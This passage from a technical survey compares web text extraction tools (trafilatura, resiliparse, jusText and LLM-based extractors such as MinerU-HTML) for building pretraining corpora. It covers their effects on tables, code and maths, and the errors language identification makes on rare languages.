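Trafilatura produced 35% fewer English tokens than resiliparse, took seven times as long and scored 2.4 points higher. The team chose Apex anyway for its speed and yield, and relied on later filters to clean the text. The team's figures need some caution because the developers were testing their own tool, with one run per version. An appendix also gives a higher yield for Apex, 57.9 billion English tokens, on what seems to be the same set of files.

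The gap between trafilatura and resiliparse is much larger here than in the other tests, probably in part because the models trained on text straight after extraction, with little filtering. The same paper also compares the FineWeb pipeline, which uses trafilatura, with the DCLM pipeline, which uses resiliparse, after rule-based filtering and deduplication. FineWeb scored 44.31 and kept 24.5 billion tokens, while DCLM scored 44.40 and kept 24.8 billion. The filters seem to have eliminated resiliparse's disadvantage by removing much of the extra text it had let through.

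This can't be the whole explanation, because the two pipelines use different rules and *Blu-WERP*, by the same team, had found almost no gap between the tools before heavy filtering. But it fits the equal scores that Li and colleagues found at the end of a strict pipeline. It also suggests that the choice of tool matters more for developers who plan to filter lightly.

### Human judgements of the main content

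Before language models were trained on trillions of tokens, researchers mostly judged extraction tools against collections of pages on which annotators had marked the main content. Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms*, combined eight such collections, totaling 3,985 pages, and ran 14 tools on them. Their score measures how closely a tool's output matches the marked words and their order, so both missing and surplus text lower it.

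By median score over all pages, trafilatura ranked second of the 14 tools, resiliparse ninth and jusText twelfth. Trafilatura was also the best single tool by mean score, according to its own documentation. The ranking varied with the kind of page, and resiliparse moved ahead of trafilatura on pages with very little boilerplate, presumably because being strict about what to keep helps little there and can still remove useful text.

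jusText had the highest score of the three tools in *Blu-WERP* and roughly matched trafilatura in the experiments of Su and colleagues and Li and colleagues, although its results on the human-marked test suggest it should be a poor choice for training data. The human-marked test and the training test measure different things, in at least two ways.

Missing text matters more in a comparison with annotators than in a data ablation. When jusText drops the second half of an article, its score for that page falls in the comparison. In an ablation, the training budget is fixed, so the model trains on text from other pages instead. As long as there are plenty of pages, a tool can lose a lot of good text without lowering the model's score. Text that the tool should have removed is more harmful, because it takes up part of the budget.

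Scores based on comparison with annotators also count every page, including those that never reach the model. If a tool reduces a page to fragments, a later filter will often remove it, so the corpus loses some text but the rest is no worse. These scores give missing words the same weight whether they belong to an explanation or a byline. Benchmarks such as ARC and MMLU probably depend much more on explanations in ordinary prose, which jusText is good at keeping.

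The human-marked scores also have problems. Bevendorff and colleagues, who include developers of resiliparse, describe the existing collections as small and dated, and agree that main content has no clear definition. On the newer pages of the Web Content Extraction Benchmark, a hobby project, resiliparse and trafilatura score almost the same, 0.797 and 0.791 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Changes to the tools and the wider range of page types may partly explain this.

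Better extraction can still produce a better model. In *Dripper* (2025), training on text extracted by a small language model gave a score 1.08 points higher than training on text extracted by trafilatura, using matched corpora of about 63 billion tokens. A closer match to annotators' extractions is a reason to run such a training test, but it doesn't establish that the resulting model will be better.

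### Equal averages and equal knowledge

The similar average scores don't show that a model learns the same things from each of the three tools' output. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly may have as few as 20 correct answers in common. CORE_V2 and the other averages also combine very different tasks, so a loss on one can cancel a gain on another.

The results support a narrower conclusion. For the general knowledge and common sense that standard benchmarks test, filtered text from one tool seems to be about as useful per token as filtered text from another. This is plausible even with such different sets of pages, because thousands of sites explain a topic like photosynthesis, and a corpus that loses half of them still contains many explanations.

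Rare facts are easier to lose than common ones. The history of a small town or the settings of an old machine may appear on only one or two sites, and for some sites nearly all the surviving pages come from a single tool. A model trained on another tool's output may then have no exposure to the fact. How often this happens is unknown, because page counts don't measure how many facts on the missing pages also appear on surviving ones. A direct test would need questions about facts that occur in only one of the corpora.

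The averages are also least informative about content, such as tables, that the tools handle very differently and standard benchmarks rarely test. Li and colleagues found differences of up to ten points between the same three tools on questions about tables.

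## Tables, code and mathematics

A paragraph of prose is usually still readable if a tool joins its lines or drops a comma. Tables, programs and formulas depend much more on layout, such as a number's column or a line's indentation. Li and colleagues give examples of what resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText do to such content, and *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) gives others from existing maths corpora.

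| Page | What a visitor sees | What extraction leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon wiki | a row for the move Zen Headbutt, with power 80 and accuracy 90% | resiliparse: "Zen Headbutt Psychic Physical 08080 09090%" |
| The same wiki | a table of moves with notes below it | trafilatura: the notes without the moves |
| Programmer's blog | 15 lines of Python | trafilatura: the whole program run together as one paragraph |
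| The same blog | the same program | jusText: no program, though the next sentence still begins "The above code" |
| Physics textbook | Q/t = kA(T₂ − T₁)/d | an adapted resiliparse: an equals sign |

In the first row, each number seems to have merged with a second copy of itself ("080" and "80"), probably a hidden one that the site uses for sorting. The problem on the textbook page is to find how much ice melts in a day if an ice box stands in a car at 35 °C. After extraction, the question breaks off at "a car at" and most of the working is gone, but the answer, 3.44 kg, remains. A model trained on this page is therefore trained on an answer that doesn't follow from the text before it.

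Lost indentation can make a program meaningless. Take this invented example:

```python
for price in basket:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

In Python, the indentation shows that only the second line belongs to the loop. Without the indentation, the program no longer runs, and a reader can't tell whether it should print one total at the end or a new one after every item. Such damage is common. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *AICC* that the code blocks trafilatura extracted had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match.

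### Training on tables

To measure the effect on a model, Li and colleagues first looked for pages with real data tables, because many sites use HTML tables only to line up text and images. They kept tables with header cells, at least ten rows and three columns, and the same number of columns in every row. These rules still let through clothing-size charts and empty calendars, so they also trained a fastText classifier on the tables' raw HTML. The good examples included tables from Wikipedia and government sites, and the bad ones included shop listings and forum indexes. A page qualified if at least one of its tables scored above 0.75.

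The team selected the pages before running any extraction tool, so that the selection would not favour one of the tools. These pages yielded 62 billion tokens with resiliparse, 59 billion with trafilatura and 21 billion with jusText.

For each tool, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a mix of 80% DCLM-Baseline and 20% table pages. They tested the models on 100 questions from WikiTableQuestions, which asks about tables from Wikipedia, and scored answers by how much their words overlapped with the correct answers. They gave the models each table in seven formats, including plain text with spaces between cells, markdown (which separates cells with vertical bars), HTML and JSON. They also tried other shares of table pages in the training mix.

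| Tool used on the table pages | Score with 10% table pages | With 20% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 10.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| trafilatura | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| jusText | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A model trained without table pages scored 1.1, even with twice as many tokens. jusText's low scores are expected, since it generally removes tables. Trafilatura's are harder to explain, because it tries to keep tables and marks their columns more clearly than resiliparse does.

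The resiliparse model did best in all seven formats, including markdown, which trafilatura produces, so a match between training and test formats doesn't explain its lead. A mismatch between the table pages and the rest of the mix doesn't explain it either, because using trafilatura for both gave a score of only 2.7.

Li and colleagues suggest that markdown symbols may hinder a model trained mostly on web text, as Meta reported when it released Llama 3. They can't rule out other causes, such as differences in how the tools treat the text around a table or whether trafilatura keeps all the cells. The Pokémon page makes lost cells a plausible cause. The similar token counts are not strong evidence against lost cells, since markdown's separators also count as tokens.

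The test has only 100 questions, and most of these results come from single training runs. Still, resiliparse led trafilatura by about eight points or more at every mix, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between trafilatura and jusText could be due to chance.

### What a general average can hide

A developer can easily miss such a weakness. DCLM-7B, the DataComp-LM team's model, was only half a point behind Meta's Llama-3-8B on CORE_V2 but 24 points behind on tables.

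| Model | WikiTableQuestions | CORE_V2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| DCLM-7B | 5.0 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| DCLM-7B with table pages in the last stage | 22.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| The same, blended with the original | 22.4 | 55.7 | 62.7 |

To repair the model, Li and colleagues repeated its last stage of training with 20% table pages in the mix. This closed 73% of the gap to Llama-3-8B but lowered the model's scores by 2.3 points on CORE_V2 and 1.4 on MMLU. They then averaged the new model's parameters with the original's, weighting the new ones at 85%. The averaged model kept nearly all of the improvement on tables, and the losses shrank to 0.3 points on CORE_V2 and 1.0 on MMLU.

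DCLM-7B was trained on text from resiliparse, which handled tables best of the three tools, so the choice of tool can't fully explain its weakness with tables. Its ordinary training mix probably contained too few useful tables, either because they are rare on the web or because later filters removed them. A developer needs both a tool that preserves tables and a pipeline that keeps enough of the pages containing them.

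If WikiTableQuestions were added to the 22 tasks in CORE_V2, even the ten-point gap between the resiliparse and jusText models would change the average by less than half a point. That is smaller than the variation the team found between repeated runs of the same smaller model, so a developer has to look at results on table tasks separately to find out whether a model can read tables.

### Training on code

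For the code experiment, Li and colleagues started with pages that contain `<pre>` elements, which tell a browser to keep spaces and line breaks as typed. Poems, song lyrics and mailing-list threads use the element too, so the team trained classifiers to pick out code. Many of the pages they wanted were tutorials, documentation and forum threads, which explain the code in ordinary language. jusText often drops the code from such pages, probably because programs contain few stop words.

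The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. In each, the model is given the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and the finished function must pass a set of tests. The team ran the tasks in five programming languages.

The training mix always included at least 25% source code from The Stack v2, which was collected mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub. When the mix included the code pages, they made up another 25%, and DCLM-Baseline supplied the rest. In the late-training setting, the team took DCLM-7B after two trillion tokens and trained it on 200 billion more. In the other setting, the team trained a new model from scratch on 276 billion tokens.

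| Tool used on the code pages | Late training: average | Python | Java | C++ | From scratch: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 25.0 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 26.6 | 18.1 |
| trafilatura | 24.0 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 25.0 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| no code pages | 22.5 | 28.1 | 23.6 | 20.9 | 18.9 |

Adding code pages late in training raised the average when resiliparse or trafilatura had extracted them, but when jusText had extracted them, the model did worse than it did without them. The three models trained on code pages again differed little on the general average, with CORE_V2 scores within 0.7 points of each other, but their HumanEval scores differed by up to 3.6 points.

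Li and colleagues suggest that resiliparse's small lead over trafilatura may come from preserving line breaks and indentation, which matter more in some languages than in others. The results for individual languages don't fit this explanation well. Indentation matters most in Python, yet trafilatura did better there in both settings. Resiliparse's largest leads were in Java and C++, where indentation doesn't affect how a program runs. The team also suggests that well-formatted code from GitHub may make up for the damaged code on web pages. The lead may also be due to chance, since it averages one point and comes from single runs.

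Code pages didn't help models trained from scratch, whichever extraction tool was used. The team tentatively suggests that HumanEval tasks look like source files, so a new model first needs a lot of source code. DCLM-7B had already trained on some source code from The Stack v2 before the late-training test. The code pages also displaced general text, and with resiliparse, MMLU fell from 62.4 to 60.8 in late training and from 50.7 to 41.8 in training from scratch.

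### Finding the formulas

Formulas are harder to extract because the web has no single way of writing them. Many authors use LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which the fraction a/b is written `\frac{a}{b}`. On many sites, a script called MathJax looks for LaTeX between dollar signs, or other markers chosen by the site, and replaces it with a typeset formula after the page loads. Common Crawl stores the page before the script runs, so an extraction tool has to find the LaTeX itself. It can't rely on dollar signs alone, because most of them on the web don't mark formulas. Other sites keep the LaTeX in an image's address or description, or use MathML, a markup language for formulas.

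For *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) added their own formula detection to resiliparse. They rejected WET files, which don't handle LaTeX correctly, and jusText, which removed sections containing maths. Their corpus contains 14.7 billion tokens from 6.3 million pages. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 5.6% of a set of easy algebra problems, compared with 3.9% for a model of the same design trained on 20 times as much general text.

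The team ran no ablation of its extraction method, so the gain may come mostly from choosing mathematical pages. The method still missed many formulas. The damaged ice-box page, for example, comes from this corpus. Paster and colleagues warn that broken formulas can cause later filters to reject good pages, so the worst-damaged sites may be missing from a corpus altogether.

In *MegaMath*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of extraction. They found that trafilatura discarded `<math>` elements, so they converted formulas in the HTML to LaTeX before extraction. They then continued training a model of about one billion parameters on maths pages from a single crawl. Its average on five maths benchmarks rose from 11.2 to 22.0 with ordinary trafilatura text and to 23.8 with the repaired formulas. Most of the gain came from training on mathematical pages, even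 with formulas missing, and the repair added 1.8 points.

### Rendering pages and cleaning them with a language model

Mahabadi and colleagues, mainly at Nvidia, built a maths dataset without writing a rule for every kind of formula. They took web addresses from four earlier maths collections, including OpenWebMath and MegaMath, and retrieved the original HTML of about 230 million pages. They then opened each page in lynx, a text-only browser. Lynx follows the page's layout, so it generally keeps formulas and indentation, but it also keeps menus and footers. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, removed this boilerplate and converted all formulas to LaTeX. After quality scoring and deduplication, 133 billion tokens remained.

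To test the corpus, the team took an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on nine trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more. Maths text made up 30% of the mix, and only the maths corpus changed between runs. In the results below, MATH is a benchmark of competition problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are coding benchmarks with stricter tests than the original HumanEval and MBPP. FineMath, Hugging Face's maths corpus, uses OpenWebMath's extraction method.

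| Maths corpus | MATH | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 34.2 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 65.2 |
| MegaMath-Web | 31.6 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 65.4 |
| FineMath-3+ | 34.6 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 67.9 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 44.2 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 68.2 |

Nemotron-CC-Math beat FineMath by 9.6 points on MATH but by only 0.3 on MMLU, another case where a large difference in a specific skill barely affects the score on a general benchmark.

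Better extraction may not account for the whole gain, because the corpora also differ in size. The test used 90 billion tokens of maths, so the model went through OpenWebMath about six times, FineMath-3+ between two and three times, and Nemotron-CC-Math less than once. Repetition can't be the full explanation, though, since MegaMath-Web is larger still and had the lowest MATH score.

The paper's headline gain of 14.3 points on MBPP+ is less convincing than the maths result. The gain is over the model trained on FineMath, whose score of 29.2 is oddly low given that it scored highest of the four on the original MBPP. The gain over the models trained on the other two corpora was about five or six points.

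Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the improvement in coding to code snippets that earlier pipelines had lost. They give the example of a blog post about multiplying matrices. The OpenWebMath and FineMath versions of the post include the words "as follow:" before each Java program but omit the program itself. Their own version keeps the programs. About 4.3 million documents in the corpus contain code.

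The instructions to Phi-4 allow it to edit the text it extracts by correcting mistakes, rewriting unclear sentences and making small changes so that code runs. For example, in one step of the physics textbook boiling water "melts", and in the cleaned version it evaporates. That correction is right, but the same freedom could introduce errors.

The team also used GPT-5.1 to grade 100 pages that appear in all four corpora, on a scale from 0 to 3. Nemotron-CC-Math scored higher than FineMath for preserving formulas (2.55 against 2.31) but lower for faithfulness to the page's content (2.44 against 2.63). GPT-5.1 compared each version with the text from lynx, so the scores could not reflect anything that lynx had lost.

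Nvidia has since applied a modified version of the method to code. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a corpus of 428 billion tokens from web pages containing code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses that corpus because standard extraction tends to destroy indentation. The corpus was the model's largest source of code in the first phase of training.

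## Language models used as extraction tools

In the Nemotron-CC-Math pipeline, the language model Phi-4 writes out each cleaned page in full, which takes a lot of computing and lets the model change the text. It takes less computing to have a language model mark which parts of a page to keep and have ordinary software copy them. MinerU-HTML, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in November 2025, works this way. Ma and colleagues used it to build AICC, a multilingual corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens from two Common Crawl snapshots.

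*Web2Text* (Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff, 2018) sorts the blocks of a page into content and boilerplate, as the older tools jusText and boilerpipe do. It uses two small neural networks. One estimates how likely each block is to be content, using 128 hand-designed features such as average word length and position on the page. The other estimates how likely two neighbouring blocks are to have each combination of labels. The software then chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole page. On 148 test pages, it had an F-measure of 88%, compared with 81% for boilerpipe.

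Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2020), in *Boilerplate Removal using a Neural Sequence Labeling Model*, criticised reliance on large sets of hand-made features. Their tool, BoilerNet, treats the page as a sequence of blocks. NeuScraper (2024) uses a small language model to label HTML elements. Its developers got promising results but, as Li and colleagues note, they trained models of at most 410 million parameters on its output.

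### How MinerU-HTML labels a page

1. **Simplify the HTML.** The software deletes scripts, styling and elements such as `<header>` and `<aside>`, which rarely hold main content. It also strips out all attributes except `class` and `id`, because their values often hint at what a block is for.
2. **Cut the page into blocks.** It cuts wherever a browser would start a new line, but keeps lists and data tables whole. It then shortens long blocks, for example by cutting a paragraph to its first 200 characters, since the model only needs enough text to recognise them. A parallel copy keeps the full blocks.
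3. **Label the blocks.** A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the shortened page and labels each block "main" or "other". It is a version of Qwen3-0.6B that the team trained on about 870,000 pages labelled by a larger language model.
4. **Restrict the output.** The software fills in the block numbers and punctuation itself, and only lets the model choose between the two labels.
5. **Rebuild the page.** The software takes the "main" blocks from the full copy and converts them to markdown. Separate rules recognise code, formulas and tables. Tables too complex for markdown stay in HTML.

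On the lentil soup page, a correct answer would label the title, ingredients and both paragraphs "main", and the menu and cookie notice "other". Simplification cuts the average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735, and the labels take 383 tokens to write.

The model writes none of the text that enters the corpus, because the software copies every block from the page. A wrong label can lose a paragraph or let an advert through, but it can't change a number or add a sentence that isn't on the page. The restriction in step 4 only guarantees that the software can read the model's answer. It improved the extraction score by about half a point in *Dripper*, the same laboratory's paper on the underlying model.

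A model that extracts text by generating it can choose any token in its vocabulary at each step, so its output may not match the page. It may repeat a passage or give a plausible but wrong date. ReaderLM-v2, which converts HTML to markdown this way, often produces repetitions and stray HTML tags on long pages.

Labelling can still produce misleading text. If the model drops a block that contains a correction, the uncorrected claim stays in the corpus. The conversion rules in step 5 can also damage a formula that the model labelled correctly.

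### One page for each template

Even a small model is too slow to run on every page in Common Crawl. Most sites generate their pages from a few templates, and Ma and colleagues use this to reduce the work.

The software groups pages with a similar HTML structure within each subdomain. It picks one page with a wide variety of elements from each group and runs the model on that page. It then turns the positions of the "main" and "other" blocks in the page's HTML into rules for what to keep and remove. Ordinary processors apply these rules to the rest of the group.

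The team counts 300 billion pages in Common Crawl, which form about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to process only 0.4% of the pages. At the 3.08 pages per second that *Dripper* reports for one Nvidia A100 chip, this would take one chip about 12 years, or a thousand chips less than five days. At the slower speed from the Web Content Extraction Benchmark (*WCXB*; Foley, 2026), it would take about 60 chip-years.

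The shortcut could fail in several ways. If the model wrongly drops the ingredients table on the chosen page, the rules may drop it from every recipe in the group, and an average group has 250 pages. The chosen page may also lack something that other pages have, such as a correction notice, so no rule will cover it. And some sites use the same box for an author's note on one page and an advert on another, so a rule based on position would keep both or remove both.

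Ma and colleagues write that the rules preserve the quality of page-by-page processing. Their benchmark is not a good test of this, because testing a copied rule requires several pages from the same site, and the benchmark's 7,887 pages come from 5,434 domains.

*PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) reduces the risk of relying on one page by having a language model analyse several pages from a publisher. The system keeps the patterns that recur and discards those that fit only one article. It also replaces automatically generated labels with looser patterns that should survive small changes. The finished rules then run without a language model. Liu and Srikanth report that these rules beat general-purpose tools and came close to rules written by hand for each publisher. But the method needs a set of sample pages for every publisher, which would be harder to arrange for the millions of small sites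 in Common Crawl.

### Accuracy on annotated pages

Ma and colleagues drew 90% of their benchmark's pages at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular sites. One person marked the main content of each page, a second corrected the marking, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. For code, formulas and tables, the team used 545 pages rich in them. The table also includes Foley's benchmark and the older human-marked collections that Bevendorff and colleagues combined.

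| Test | What the score compares | MinerU-HTML | trafilatura | resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, all pages | sequences of five tokens | 81.82 | 63.58 | 62.33 |
| Code blocks | characters | 90.93 | 13.05 | 6.41 |
| Formulas | characters | 93.99 | 61.07 | 67.78 |
| Tables | rows, columns and cells | 73.88 | 34.05 | 2.27 |
| Older collections | sequences of five tokens | 80.02 | 78.33 | 72.25 |
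| Foley | words, in any order | 82.7 | 79.1 | 79.7 |

MinerU-HTML leads trafilatura by 18 points on its developers' own benchmark, but by less than 2 on the older collections and less than 4 on Foley's pages. Even a fair benchmark can favour its developers' tool, because the developers decide what counts as main content. In this one, reader comments count but user names and timestamps don't. The older collections also consist largely of articles, which most tools handle well.

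Foley's results show that the model helps on some types of page but not others. MinerU-HTML and trafilatura score almost the same on articles, 92.8 and 92.4. On forums, MinerU-HTML scores 79.4 and trafilatura 57.5, probably because trafilatura mistakes many posts for comments. On documentation pages, MinerU-HTML scores five points lower than trafilatura. Foley's own tool, which sorts pages by type before applying rules, had the best overall score, 85.9. However, Foley had tuned it on these same pages and did not run MinerU-HTML on the pages held back for a final test.

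The code and formula scores are more impressive, since the gaps are so large and the damage is easy to see in examples. The table scores are harder to interpret because Resiliparse scores only 2.27, yet in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model trained on its text answered questions about tables best. Resiliparse doesn't mark rows and columns the way this score requires, but a model can apparently still learn from the cells.

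Newer versions score higher on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, with 7,809 pages. The model in *Dripper* scored 87.8, or 89.3 when trafilatura handled the pages that were too long for the model or for which it returned nothing. Version 1.1, released in March 2026, scored 90.0, according to OpenDataLab's *MinerU-HTML*. It uses a different base model and, according to OpenDataLab's *MinerU-HTML-v1.1-hunyuan0.5B-compact*, can read 256,000 tokens at once, up from 32,000. Foley tested the older, Qwen-based model.

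Ma and colleagues also had a DeepSeek model compare 10,000 pairs of texts extracted from the same pages by MinerU-HTML and trafilatura. The model chose MinerU-HTML's version 72% of the time, weighted by how common each length difference was. It usually chose the longer text, whichever tool had produced it. The longer texts may have contained more of the article, or the model may just have been biased toward length.

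### A gain of one point in training

To test the effect on a model, Ma and colleagues ran both tools on the same two snapshots from 2023. They put both sets of text through identical language identification, rule-based filters, blocklists and deduplication. This left 372 billion tokens from MinerU-HTML and 317 billion from trafilatura. For each set, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens.

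The average score over 13 benchmarks was 50.82% with MinerU-HTML and 49.74% with trafilatura. Most of the gain came from general knowledge scores, which rose by 1.9 points, while reasoning and reading comprehension scores each rose by half a point or less. *Dripper* reports the same averages, so it appears to describe the same experiment.

The team gives one result per corpus, so the gain of 1.08 points could be partly chance. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models with five random seeds on each of two corpora and found standard deviations just under 0.4 points on CORE. Li and colleagues' repeated runs varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points. If the 13-benchmark average is about as noisy, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points. The gain would then be about one to two standard deviations, which is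 suggestive but not conclusive.

The scores during training are also mixed. The MinerU-HTML model was ahead at 14 of 15 checkpoints, and its lead averaged 0.7 points over all 15. The lead disappeared at 54.5 billion tokens, when the model's average fell 0.8 points from the previous checkpoint. All the checkpoints come from the same two runs, so they can't show whether one run was lucky throughout.

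In an independent test, Yu and colleagues extracted text from the same 18 million English pages with resiliparse, trafilatura, jusText and the Dripper model, then applied RefinedWeb's rules to each version. At 400 million parameters, the four CORE scores spanned 1.9 points, and the published figures imply that Dripper scored highest and resiliparse lowest. At 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were within 0.3 points of each other, and Dripper was marginally below resiliparse. These larger models went through their text several times, unlike those of Ma and colleagues, which may have affected the result.

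The two experiments suggest that better extraction has at most a small effect on general benchmarks. Neither included a coding test, although MinerU-HTML improves code more than any other kind of text. Running Dripper on the 18 million pages took 1,366 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, nearly six times as long as training a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

### Cleaning the text after extraction

A language model can also clean text that another tool has extracted. For *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or describe what was wrong with it. The model produced 547 descriptions, which the team checked and merged into eight categories, such as navigation, spam and contact details. Overall, 14% of the lines counted as low-quality. Two people reviewed a sample of 726 lines, and their average agreement with the model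 was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The team then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text scored higher on HellaSwag than models trained on the unfiltered text, and reached their target scores faster, even with up to 25% less data.

HellaSwag is only one benchmark. The filter treats programming code and bibliographic references as low-quality, so it may remove material whose loss would not lower HellaSwag scores. The small classifier also labels each line on its own, whereas GPT-4o mini received up to 15 consecutive lines. Without that context, it is hard to tell whether "Continue" is a button or a line of dialogue.

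Yu and colleagues' ReScraper combines extraction and cleaning in one 0.6-billion-parameter model. It first removes boilerplate lines, a step it learned from Dripper's output, and then keeps, trims, deletes or rewrites the page. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on its output scored 27.3 on CORE, compared with 25.3 when trained on text processed with resiliparse and then RefinedWeb's rules.

Without the rewritten pages, which supply about 11% of the tokens, the score fell to 25.2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on text that ReScraper wrote itself, which brings back the risk of invented content. The rewrites are close to the originals on an automatic similarity measure, but changing one date or name would barely affect it.

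Yu and colleagues also chose this version because it scored highest of several they tried, so part of its lead may be luck. The others scored 25.4 to 26.6. Their five-seed test at 400 million parameters is stronger evidence, because ReScraper's lowest score there was higher than UltraX's highest. UltraX is a language model that only edits text already extracted by resiliparse.

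## Language identification and its errors

After extraction, a pipeline identifies each page's language. The label determines which corpus the page joins and which stop words and other settings the later filters apply to it. FineWeb kept a page only if fastText gave English a score of at least 0.65. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of documents passed and that the other 60% became the raw material for the FineWeb2 dataset.

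### How an identifier scores a page

Most identifiers for web text look at short sequences of characters, because languages differ a lot in which ones they use. "Ght" is common in English, for example, and almost absent from Spanish. An identifier built on fastText works like this:

1. **Split the text.** The software lists the words and the short character sequences inside them. "Night" contains "nig", "igh" and "ght".
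2. **Look up a vector for each piece.** A vector is a list of numbers. The model learned these numbers from training texts in known languages.
3. **Average the vectors.** If the text has *n* pieces with vectors x₁ to xₙ, the text as a whole gets v = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n.
4. **Turn the average into probabilities.** Each language k has its own vector, which the model multiplies with v to get a score sₖ. The language's probability is exp(sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all languages. With many languages, fastText uses a faster method that gives similar results.
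5. **Apply the threshold.** The pipeline takes the most likely language and drops the page if its probability is too low.

The identifier's probabilities add up to 1 across the languages it covers. If a page is in another language, the identifier still divides the probability among the languages it covers, often assigning most of it to a close relative of the page's language. The standard fastText identifier covers 176 languages.

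### Short, mixed and non-standard text

A short text has few pieces to average, so a couple of foreign names can decide the result. In *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues report errors by GlotLID, a fastText identifier that covers about 1,900 languages. It labelled the English line "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the title of a piano quartet by Gabriel Fauré as Afrikaans.

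Non-standard spelling causes similar errors. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran fastText on each line of several English corpora and checked 200 lines from each that it had labeled non-English. In a corpus of stories, 55 of the 200 were plain English, many of them snippets of dialogue. One misclassified line, from a corpus of novels, described birds "circlin ova dem trees". In C4, only 3 of the 200 were plain English.

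The classifier has far more text to average over in a whole page than in a single line, so an ordinary article in standard English should rarely fail language identification. The pages most likely to fail are short, full of names, or written in a dialect such as African American Language.

When a page mixes languages, its language score averages over them. Suppose a Welsh town council posts a notice in Welsh and English, and fastText gives English a probability of 0.55. The page then fails FineWeb's English test. FineWeb2 starts from the pages that failed this test but contains no English, so it may include the notice as Welsh or drop it. An English page that scores 0.6 because of its spelling can likewise end up in neither corpus, or in FineWeb2 under the wrong language.

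A language identifier's score is its confidence in a label for the whole page, and doesn't measure how much of the page is in that language. A long English article with a French cookie notice at the end can easily pass even a strict threshold, so some text in other languages remains in an English corpus.

### Why rare languages fare worst

An error rate that hardly affects English can ruin the corpus of a rare language. Three quantities determine how much of a corpus is really in the language on its label:

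- **Prevalence (p)** is the share of all pages that are in the language.
- **Recall (r)** is the share of those pages that the identifier finds.
- **The false-positive rate (f)** is the share of all other pages that wrongly get the label.

Out of every page crawled, a share pr gets the label correctly and a share (1 − p)f gets it by mistake. Precision, the share of labelled pages that are correct, is therefore:

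*precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)*

If a language accounts for 1 page in 100,000, an identifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of only about 0.9%. Among 10 million pages, 100 are in the language, and the identifier finds 95 of them. It also mislabels about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 pages as being in the language, so only 95 of the roughly 10,095 labelled pages are in it.

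| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 48.7% |

The first row shows why a good test score can mislead. Test sets usually contain similar amounts of text in each language, so every language is common in them. Perfect recall wouldn't help much, since it would raise the precision in the third row only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The false-positive rate has to fall a hundredfold before about half the corpus is in the right language.

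False positives are concentrated in rare languages that are related to a major language, because the two share many character sequences. Rare languages that look unlike any major one get few false positives.

### What people found when they checked the labels

Many researchers considered language identification solved when Caswell, Breiner and colleagues published *Language ID in the Wild* (2020). They trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages, and these did well on ordinary test sets. But when people checked the web text the identifiers had collected, the labels were right only about 5% of the time for many of the rarer languages. Some of the errors came from badly converted PDFs and from text with a space between every letter.

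In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 corpora that other teams had released. They found wrong labels in many large datasets. They also found incorrect and inconsistent language codes, so a user could download the wrong language even when the language identifier had classified the text correctly.

*CommonLID* is a more recent test, from January 2026. Common Crawl and its partners asked more than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, to highlight text in their own languages on pages from Common Crawl and an older web corpus. The set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have more than 100 lines. The table compares scores on this set with scores on FLORES+, a collection of professional translations in fairly formal prose. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the languages each identifier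 covers.

| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID varieties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| fastText (218-language version) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
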